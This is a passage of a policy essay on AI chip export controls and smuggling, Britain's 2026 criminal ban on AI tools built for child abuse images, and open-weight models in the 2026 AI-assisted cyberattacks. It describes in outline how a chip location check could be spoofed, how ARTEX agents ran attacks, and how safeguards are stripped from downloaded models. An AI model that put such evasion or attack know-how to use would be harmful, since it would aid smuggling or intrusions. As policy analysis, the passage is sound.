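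President Trump went further in December 2025 and announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200. A January 2026 rule lets officials approve such sales case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, tightens the controls again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company. An exporter also needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Until November, a Chinese company could generally use a Malaysian data centre to rent remote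 access to chips that it could not legally buy.

That amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. On the assumptions used earlier for treaty limits, 760 chips would take about five weeks to perform 10^24 operations, the most the draft treaty on superintelligence would allow, and about a year to perform 10^25. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group linked to work as one. A Chinese company could therefore rent slightly less than the limit from each of several unconnected data centres, although splitting a training run between them would slow it.

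### How many chips were smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate. It combines two methods and puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One method of estimating how many chips were smuggled into China starts from indictments and press investigations. The alleged cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly 90% of that. Epoch AI then adjusts the total down for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, and up for undetected smuggling. If half of the alleged computing power arrived and investigators detected a quarter of the trade, the total would be 141,000 divided by 0.25, or 564,000 H100-equivalents, close to this method's median of 530,000. The detection rate could plausibly be from 10% to 80%, which is the main reason the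 estimate's range is so wide.

The other method starts from the black market inside China. It multiplies the number of dealers, somewhere between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be a few hundred or more than ten thousand. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which gives a median of 700,000. The two results are similar, but the evidence for both probably includes some of the same chips, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent sources would be.

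Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs records often differ for innocent reasons, but a gap of more than $3 billion is what large-scale smuggling would produce.

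Epoch AI's figures imply that China made or legally bought about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The smuggled share of China's computing power then depends on which end of the range of smuggling estimates is right.

| Estimate | Smuggled | Made or bought legally | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 1.2 million | 19% |
| Median | 660,000 | 1.2 million | 35% |
| High | 1.6 million | 1.2 million | 57% |

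These figures leave out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes it and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The median smuggling estimate is about a quarter of that total.

Smuggling a third of China's computing power is a large leak, but whether the controls failed depends on how much China would have bought without them. The world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If China would otherwise have owned a fifth of them, or 4.4 million, perfectly enforced controls would have kept out 3.2 million, and smuggling recovered about a fifth of that. If China would have owned only a tenth, smuggling recovered about two thirds of what the controls would have kept out. Nobody knows what share China would have owned, though its size and wealth make a fifth more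 plausible than a tenth.

For many Chinese buyers, the ban has worked as a price in Cooter's sense. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, and Epoch AI reports that they can cost 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. A company that badly wants chips can pay the markup, but it gets fewer for its money, so the controls still reduce China's computing power even when every shipment gets through.

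### Prosecutions and Huang's testimony

American prosecutors can charge the middlemen, who face punishment for exporting chips illegally rather than a price for exporting them. In a Florida case that Fortune (2026) describes, prosecutors alleged that two men set up a fake property company in Tampa and used it to ship 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. The authorities stopped two further shipments, one containing ten supercomputers and the other 50 H200 chips. In March 2026 prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, on charges of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme.

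The Supermicro case is much larger than the Florida one. According to Epoch AI, the servers could have held about 80,000 chips, and prosecutors say a front company passed most of the servers on to China through brokers. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth that arrived, in April and May 2025. Catching one scheme of this size matters more than catching dozens like the Florida one. The courts have not yet tested most of these allegations.

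The other very large case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia later counted about 86,000 at its sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips may have gone to China or elsewhere.

Senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about Megaspeed on 3 December 2026. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying "I do believe that computers are being smuggled". According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's chips had been smuggled into China. He said Nvidia had complied with the rules. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, which had blocked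 some of Nvidia's inspections. The Justice Department is also investigating.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang did not tell the senators how many chips Megaspeed had received. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) calls this the most important question for the hearings and sees signs of a serious compliance failure at Nvidia. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia partner in November 2023, four days after changing owners and three weeks after US export controls tightened. It had no customers and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, but then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

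A chip maker earns the same from a chip whether the chip stays in Malaysia or moves on to China, and a criminal case usually requires proof that the seller knew about the diversion. The maker therefore has little reason to look closely at a promising customer. It resembles a reckless developer more than a malicious one. The government could change its behaviour by imposing a financial penalty for not knowing where its chips go, for example a fixed charge for every restricted chip it cannot account for.

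### The effect on Chinese models

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. CAISI, the American government's centre for evaluating AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. DeepSeek estimated the gap at three to six months in its paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

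Some measures show almost no gap between American and Chinese models. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Business Today (2026), says the gap has "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March. A small gap in scores can still represent several months of work, for the reason that weakened Abiri's comparison. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot published its Kimi K3 model's results on 35 tests that Moonshot had chosen. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but was behind the best American model, Claude Fable 5, which it beat on only 12.

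A large disadvantage in computing power can produce a short delay when the field moves fast, so a gap of seven months is compatible with controls that have left China very short of chips. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Suppose that the computation used in leading training runs grows fourfold a year in both countries, and that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. Effective computing power then grows twelvefold a year, and a country with a seventh as much is ln 7/ln 12 years behind, or a little over nine months.

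By the same arithmetic, China would be about two months further behind without the smuggled third of its computing power, and about three months closer if its computing power doubled. This assumes that developers use a constant share of their country's chips for training and learn nothing from each other, which is clearly false, so the results show only the rough size of the effect.

It is much harder to say how much of the actual gap the controls caused, because we can't observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, so they might have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls. They also learn from American models, including by distillation, which narrows the gap regardless of their hardware. The United States has tightened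 and loosened the rules so often that no period shows the effect of a stable policy.

DW reports that Chinese companies responded to the chip curbs by concentrating on open models built on "good enough" technology. A company with few chips gains more from an efficient training method than a company with many. But if a Chinese company publishes its method, American companies can use it on many more chips, so efficiency alone will not necessarily close the gap with them.

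Chinese chips have partly made up for the shortage. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, after official Nvidia exports stopped. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If Meituan is right, the controls have not prevented China from training large models on its own hardware, although they limit how many it can train and how quickly.

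The controls could matter more from now on. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests the gap may be widening because American companies use AI to develop their next models faster. Running thousands of AI research agents takes many chips, so a country short of chips may fall behind in research as well as in training.

### What satellites can see

The largest AI development projects leave visible traces. Epoch AI, a private research group, tracks 99 AI data centres using satellite images, building permits and company statements. According to Epoch AI, the biggest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, can draw 1,246 megawatts for its computers. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

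Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) shows how much an outsider can learn about a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia without China's cooperation. It follows the campus from the clearing of the land in October 2023. Epoch AI inferred that the first building began operating about 20 months later, partly from streaks of colour left in an image by spinning cooling-tower fans. Steam above the towers and cars outside helped it make similar inferences about other buildings. By August 2026 the site had an estimated 170 megawatts of power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips.

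Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computing power per megawatt as Horinger. The controls force China to rely on less efficient chips, which makes its data centres larger and easier to find.

Satellites have clear limits, though. Epoch AI's survey covered only about 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026, according to its *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find, and that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better. But Koonin's objection still applies, because no image shows what the chips are computing. At this scale, observers are most likely to confuse a data centre that trains a new model with one that answers questions from millions of customers.

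Small projects are practically impossible to detect. The table's figures are based on chips like the H100, in eight-chip servers that draw about 10 kilowatts each, and on the usual rule that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training data.

| Task | Operations | Chips | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt a 70-billion-parameter model using 10 million word fragments | 4 × 10^18 | 8 | 22 minutes | 10 kW |
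| Train that model from scratch on 15 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | 1,000 | 6 months | 1.3 MW |
| Train a model at Aguirre's proposed cap | 10^27 | 500,000 | 2 months | 600 MW |

The first task needs about as much power as four or five electric kettles, and running a large model takes only a little more. A server with eight H200 chips has 1.1 terabytes of memory, which is enough for a model with up to about a trillion parameters, by longform.social's estimate. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need at least two such servers.

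The middle row, at a thousand chips, matches the size of Koonin's example, and a determined buyer could hide that many in an ordinary warehouse. Chip controls can therefore slow states and large companies, but they do almost nothing to stop a malicious developer from adapting someone else's model, because that takes only one server, which the developer can rent.

### What location checks could add

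A company like Nvidia now has to send people to find out where its chips are, and a customer can refuse to let them in. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require restricted chips to have a way to verify their location.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 750 kilometres away, since light travels 1,500 kilometres, there and back, in that time. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler cannot speed up the reply, so to cheat they would have to extract the key and leave a device near the server that answers for the missing chip.

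Such checks would have helped most in a case like Megaspeed's. If 50,000 chips had stopped responding, Nvidia would have known within days and could have halted further deliveries. The checks would also make it practical to charge for unaccounted-for chips. But a missing response would not show where a chip is, and the chip may only be broken or unplugged. Chips already in China would be unaffected unless their owners chose to install the check.

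Location checks would also miss remote access, because a company in Shanghai can rent a chip that stays in Malaysia. At the December hearing, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The November rule depends on data centres knowing who their customers are, which shell companies are designed to prevent. McGuire points out that American rules also do not stop companies from selling chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. One of Megaspeed's main suppliers was the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker.

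### Rewarding foreign buyers

The United States also encourages foreign buyers to choose American AI. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program, which offers government support, including finance, to companies that sell packages of American chips, models and services abroad. The aim is to have other countries build on American systems before China has enough chips to offer an alternative. Even when announcing the November restrictions, BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that runs the controls, said the government is committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology".

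The results so far are mostly data centres, which show strong demand abroad but are poor evidence that the programme is working. Epoch AI projected that a data centre for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates would have 250,000 H100-equivalents by December 2026 and 2 million by the start of 2028, about as many as all of China had at the end of 2025. OpenAI announced that project two months before Trump signed the order. Epoch AI also lists large sites in Indonesia and in Malaysia, where companies had started building even earlier.

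Promotion and control can also conflict in Malaysia, which is both a large market for American chips and a main route for smuggling them. The US government now wants to encourage sales there but requires a licence for most of them. Its exemption for buyers with American parent companies partly resolves this conflict by giving Malaysian customers a reason to rent from American-owned data centres, where Washington can more easily enforce its conditions.

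The offer of chips to China had a disappointing start, with China restricting imports of the H20 when the United States lifted its own restriction on the chip in July 2025. A reward has no effect on a government that would rather not depend on the country offering it. The offer is more attractive in the Gulf, partly because buyers there cannot get comparable chips in such numbers elsewhere and know that Washington can block the sale. The controls therefore give the reward much of its value, because access to the best chips would give the United States little influence if anyone could buy them freely.

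### Whether the controls help Huawei

Critics argue that the controls have given Huawei a protected market. Chinese companies that preferred Nvidia's chips and software had to switch, and their purchases now fund Huawei's next designs. Huawei's growing share of the Chinese market is evidence for this. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei and its manufacturing partner were on track to make enough processors to meet large domestic demand.

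IFP answers that Huawei lacks the means to make AI chips at scale, because the United States and its allies also restrict the sale of chipmaking equipment. The SemiAnalysis forecast counts processors, which are of limited use without fast memory. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China makes for it, the 2028 figure would rise only to about 11%. IFP adds that Beijing would create demand for Chinese chips even if American ones were available, for instance by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. China's reaction to the H20 supports this.

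Both sides can be right, because the two kinds of control have different effects. Refusing to sell China chips raises demand for Huawei's, but the equipment controls limit how many Huawei can make. A ban on chips alone would be close to a subsidy for Huawei. With both in place, Huawei has a larger share of a market that is short of chips. The shortage may not last, because Huawei plans to stack circuits in layers from about 2030 and China is developing its own advanced lithography machines, which Epoch AI does not expect before about 2030. McGuire expects Congress to tighten the equipment controls by the end of 2026.

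Selling China better chips would immediately add to its computing power, though it is not clear that it would slow Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so even the one million H200s that IFP thinks the January rule could allow would exceed both Huawei's entire output for 2026 and the median estimate of everything smuggled through 2025.

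## Britain's criminal ban on AI built to make child abuse images

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which became law on 29 April, created an offence of building or adapting AI to make sexual images of children. Chip controls can hardly affect this kind of malicious development. Parent Zone's *New laws to clamp down on AI-generated sexual abuse* (2025) describes Britain as the first country to introduce such offences.

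### What the law forbids

British law already prohibited the images, whether made with a camera or a computer, but not the software built to make them. The government's May 2026 factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that offenders adapt off-the-shelf models for this purpose and make significant profits by selling them to other offenders.

The Act makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. A thing can be a program, a file or a service, so the offence also covers someone who sells access to a tool without handing over a copy. The maximum sentence is five years in prison throughout the United Kingdom. In England, Wales and Scotland, anyone sentenced to at least a year also goes on the sex offenders register. If a company commits the offence, a director or manager who agreed to it is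 guilty too.

Someone who receives such a tool without asking for it has a defence if they get rid of it within a reasonable time. So does someone who possesses or supplies one without knowing, or having reason to suspect, what it is. Other defences cover criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator.

The offence did not take effect when the Act became law. The Act lets ministers in London choose the starting date for England and Wales, while the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities choose their own. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police, explains that ministers are bringing the Act into force in stages. The official text still listed this offence as not in force in late August 2026. Ministers may have started it since then, as Powell's *MOJ circular* reports they have done with offences on child abduction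 and pornography. In October, a government spokesperson said Britain had banned these models, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026). Parliament had approved a ban, but police cannot charge anyone with the offence until it is in force.

### Purpose rather than capability

The words "made or adapted for use" separate these tools from general image generators. A general model may be able to produce an illegal image, but its developer did not build it to do so. The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, bans systems for what they can do, whatever their builders intended.

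British law already uses purpose to define other criminal tools. The Fraud Act 2006, for example, makes it a crime to supply an article knowing that it was designed or adapted for fraud. This approach works well when people who build a tool for crime are easy to tell apart from everyone else, but less well for software that breaks into computers, because people who test a company's security need much the same programs as those who attack it.

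The ban will still be hard to apply in some cases. Suppose someone adapts a general model to make adult pornography, removes its safeguards and does not care what customers do with it. That person is reckless about child abuse images but may not have adapted the model to make them. The Act does not specify whether making such images has to be the main purpose, so the courts may have to decide.

Parliament dealt with recklessness more directly in a companion offence, which covers "nudification" tools that make fake intimate images of adults and has applied in England and Wales since 29 June 2026. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on it. A prosecutor only has to prove that a reasonable person would think the tool was made or supplied for that use, whatever the maker privately intended. The maximum sentence is three years,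 and the offence does not cover possession.

Makers and suppliers of nudification tools have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool's use without the consent of the person shown. This works like a safe harbour, because it protects companies that build good safeguards from prosecution. The defence makes sense for images of adults, who can consent to them. The offence on child abuse images has no such defence, because no safeguard could make a tool built for that purpose acceptable.

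### Permission to test ordinary models

The law on images unintentionally made it legally risky for developers of ordinary models to test their safeguards. To check whether its model would refuse to make a child abuse image, a company had to prompt it for one. If the safeguards failed, the test produced an illegal image and the tester risked prosecution. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records the government telling the House of Lords that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy". The news site DIGIT reported that developers therefore could not run these tests, and that charities could only remove images after someone had made them.

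The Act lets ministers make regulations that give a defence to authorised testers, who could investigate whether someone had built a tool to make illegal images and whether an ordinary model could produce them. The original bill provided only for testing connected with tools built to make child abuse images, but in November 2025 the government extended the power to other offences, including those on extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it and withdraw it.

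Testers need this kind of protection to test thoroughly because rare failures take many attempts to find. If a model's safeguards fail once in every 1,000 attempts, a tester who tries 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. It takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and each failure produces an illegal image. Developers also change their models often, so a result for one version may not hold for the next.

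The Act therefore combines prohibition with steering. It makes malicious developers liable to prison and removes a legal risk for developers who want their models to be safe. Removing that risk is only a modest incentive, because the testing provision does not require anyone to test a model or fix one that fails, so a reckless developer can ignore it. The nudification offence adds some pressure, since a company that has never tested its model would struggle to show that it took all reasonable steps.

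The power to make these regulations took effect on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make the regulations and authorise specific testers.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation has counted

The best-known figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF analysts assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as illegal in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The monthly average therefore almost tripled, from 376 to about 1,050. InternetUA notes that these figures cover only still images.

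The factsheet separately reports that the IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%. That percentage implies that it found only 13 in 2024.

| Period | What the IWF counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 and 2025 together | AI images and videos assessed | More than 15,000 |
| 2024 | AI videos | 13 |
| 2025 | AI videos | 3,443 |
| 2025 | AI still images | 4,512 |
| January to June 2026 | AI still images | 6,310 |

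The numbers in the table do not rise steadily. Subtracting the images and videos for 2025 from the two-year total leaves more than 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them still images. If the IWF counted the same way throughout, the number of still images fell by more than a third in 2025, before Parliament passed the law, and then rose sharply. One likely reason for such swings is that analysts sometimes find a large collection in one place.

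Other published figures use different units. DIGIT reported that the IWF removed 426 pieces of abuse material between January and October 2025, about twice as many as a year earlier. These cannot be individual images counted in the same way as the 4,512, and are probably reports or web pages, which can contain many images. InternetUA says that a service where children can directly report images of themselves had received 420 reports of images they believed someone had faked or altered by early October 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

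None of these figures measures how much material exists. They depend on what the public reports, where analysts look and whether analysts can recognise an image as AI-generated, which becomes harder as the images become more realistic. They also count images rather than the tools the new offence covers, and one tool can produce thousands of images.

### Too early to measure an effect

*Rapid rise in AI-generated child abuse content, warns watchdog* (Milmo, 2026) reports that campaigners warn regulation is struggling to keep up with the technology. The campaigners may be right, but the 2026 figures cannot show whether the new offence works, because they stop at the end of June and the offence was not yet in force in late August.

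After the offence takes effect, a rise in the number of images analysts find will not show that it has failed, because nobody can observe how many there would have been without it. Suppose tools made in Britain produce 5% of these images, and the total would double from 5,000 to 10,000 without the law. If the law eliminated every British tool, the total would still rise by 90%, to 9,500. A fall would not show that the law had worked either, since the number of still images apparently fell in 2025, before the offence was in force.

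Evidence about the tools would be more useful. Police could record how many they find for sale and at what price. Rising prices would suggest that sellers had become scarcer or more cautious. Authorised testers could report how often ordinary models fail their tests.

The new offence will not apply to anything people did before it came into force. Even if it started in the autumn, few cases would have had time to reach a verdict. Courts have, however, convicted people for the images themselves. In October 2024 a court in Bolton jailed a man for 18 years for offences that included using AI to turn photographs of real children into abuse images. He had also encouraged others to rape children, so his sentence is a poor guide to what someone would receive for the images alone.

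### Why this ban is easier to defend

Only investigators and testers have a lawful use for a tool built to make child abuse images, and the Act provides defences for them. Sandberg's complaint that bans restrain honest people more than criminals therefore hardly applies here, and even a small reduction in abuse would justify the ban.

Intent is also easier to prove than it would be for most AI systems, because prosecutors can use a seller's advertisements and messages to customers as evidence. Koonin's objection that inspectors cannot tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one matters less here, since police can start with a suspect or an advertisement instead of monitoring every computer that can run a model.

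The harm from these tools also grows with the number of people who make and use them, so stopping one maker can protect some children even if others continue. But arrests may reduce the harm by less than the share of sellers jailed, because customers can switch to another seller and copies of a tool remain after its maker goes to prison. If police jailed three of ten equally popular sellers, for example, sales might fall by much less than 30%.

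Some of the ban's value does not depend on deterrence. People who build these tools deserve punishment for the harm they do to children, and prison makes it hard for them to build more tools. The offence also lets police intervene when they find a tool but no images. Deterrence should work best on people who sell the tools for profit, since they can move to another business if the risk becomes too high. It will probably work less well on people with a sexual motive.

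### Foreign makers, anonymous sellers and general models

The offence applies to anyone in the United Kingdom and to British citizens and companies abroad, but generally not to foreigners who make a tool in another country. If Britain was the first country with such an offence, many of those makers may be breaking no law at home. This is a reason for other governments to pass similar laws, and the IWF (2026) has urged the European Union to act.

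The ban on possession partly makes up for this, because a British customer who buys from a foreign seller commits an offence. Chinese buyers of smuggled chips face only a higher price, but these customers also risk prison, although the police have to find them first.

Anonymity makes that difficult. The factsheet describes an anonymous web page that linked to models made to imitate 128 named victims of abuse. When police cannot identify the person behind a page, they may still be able to get it taken down. Under the Act, an internet company that stores such a tool for a user is liable only if it knows what the tool is and fails to remove it promptly. The company is a chokepoint, like the DNA supplier in Koonin's example, but only if it has a presence in Britain or cooperates. The government has also tightened the rules on sharing the images. DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material*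 (2026) announced in November that platforms must remove users as soon as they share abuse material.

The ban's largest gap is probably that it does not cover general models, which people can use to make the same images. A user who makes such an image commits a crime, but a developer who releases a model with weak safeguards does not commit the new offence. The IWF's head of policy says technology companies have a duty to build tools that nobody can abuse in this way, according to InternetUA. The new offence imposes no such duty, and the testing provision helps only developers who choose to use it. Even a model that passes every test may become unsafe if people can download and alter it.

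## Open-weight models and the AI-assisted cyberattacks of 2026

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets a complete working copy, can run it without contacting the developer again, and can remove its safeguards. If the developer later deletes the weights from its website, the downloaded copies keep working. By contrast, a company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it, close accounts and replace a faulty version overnight.

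According to the argument for steering, no rule will stop malicious developers, so benign systems have to contain the damage those developers do. The cyberattacks of late 2026 are a test of both claims, because many attackers used cheap open models while some defenders had early access to much stronger ones.

### A hacking tool that outlived its removal

Published software is as hard to withdraw as a published model. ARTEX is a program that directs a language model during a cyberattack. The operator sets a goal, and the program splits it into steps, carries them out and chooses what to try next, often against many targets at once. It appeared in July 2026 as an open-source tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weak points. Criminals and state-sponsored hackers soon adopted it.

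ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). A count between June and late November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers. People could clearly still get the tool after it left GitHub, though it might have spread even faster if it had stayed.

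### How large the wave of attacks was

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It explained that attackers were combining tools like ARTEX with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). These resellers sell unauthorised access to models that companies run on their own servers, so open-weight models are only part of the problem. The companies can at least look for the resellers' accounts and close them.

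Japan has more precise numbers, because companies there must report a leak of personal information within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the whole previous financial year it received 1,256 breach reports, or three to four a day. The comparison probably exaggerates the rise in attacks, since one break-in at a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to report a leak. AI probably played a role in many of the breaches, but this has not been proven.

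*Japan's Cyberattack Surge Tests Its Push to Strengthen Defenses* (Anderson, O'Neill and Gale, 2026) cites a researcher at the security firm TrendAI who attributes many of the attacks to Russian-speaking criminal groups and suspects that some of them work with North Korean hackers. Other experts blame AI agents and open-source hacking tools for making it easier to exploit Japan's outdated systems and overcome the language barrier.

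The FBI warned on 5 December that hackers had been using such tools against government, police and other critical organisations worldwide since at least October. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau did not identify the attackers or announce any arrests. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, had responded to "numerous" incidents but did not give a count or separate attempts from successful break-ins.

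CrowdStrike, a security firm, found that a group based in China had used ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations in October and had planted malware at nine of them. Microsoft described a group aligned with the Chinese state whose agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 customers. In several attacks, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the organisation.

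These cases strongly support the claim that some actors will ignore the rules. Hacking was already a crime, and a foreign gang or intelligence service has no reason to obey a law about which AI models it may run. There is less evidence that AI lets one beginner do the work of a team, because most of the attackers that investigators have described are organised groups, and people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation in which the attacker gave an agent very basic instructions and it found a way in after 90 minutes. That attacker may have been a beginner, or an expert who didn't think more detailed instructions were necessary.

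### Chinese open models in American companies

Open models are also popular with law-abiding companies. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs found that both start-ups and large companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

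The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative. The contracting rule would be a form of steering, because a company could keep its Chinese model if it gave up federal work.

These measures could make American companies less dependent on a rival's technology, but they would not affect hackers, who don't depend on federal contracts. An American open model would be as useful to a hacker as an equally capable Chinese one, and just as impossible to recall. Chip controls do not keep hackers from using open models either, since a hacker can run a large model on one or two rented servers.

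### The PHP emergency

Defenders also used AI to look for weaknesses. The best-documented example involves PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use it.

In 2024 one of PHP's core developers found a flaw in how PHP manages memory. The small security team considered several fixes, and *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) explains the problem with each. One would have broken some existing code, another would have made servers easier to knock offline, and a third would have required changes to thousands of add-ons. Work on a fix repeatedly stalled because nobody had found a practical way to exploit the flaw.

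The flaw became urgent in 2026, after researchers examined PHP with AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 11 August a researcher at the security firm Calif reported that this flaw and a related one could let an outsider take control of a web server. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits also found both flaws while auditing PHP. The PHP team made the fix its top priority and planned to release it on 22 October.

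The flaws stayed secret for ten weeks. On the afternoon of 20 October, their official identification numbers began circulating online with an exaggerated severity score. That evening Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies survived after the firm deleted it. Early the next morning Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the fix in advance, shipped it to customers before the official release.

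The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that funds some of PHP's developers, objected that attackers could now study the fix while everyone else waited for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of attacks had justified releasing the fix early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, finds those reports unconvincing and thinks the company was wrong to release it.

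PHP's developers released fixes for the two flaws, which became known as "PHP2Shell", on 21 October, a day ahead of schedule. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) told everyone running PHP to update at once. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day, and *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching around the world.

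*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) cites a report from the internet company Cloudflare of early attacks on the morning of the release. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

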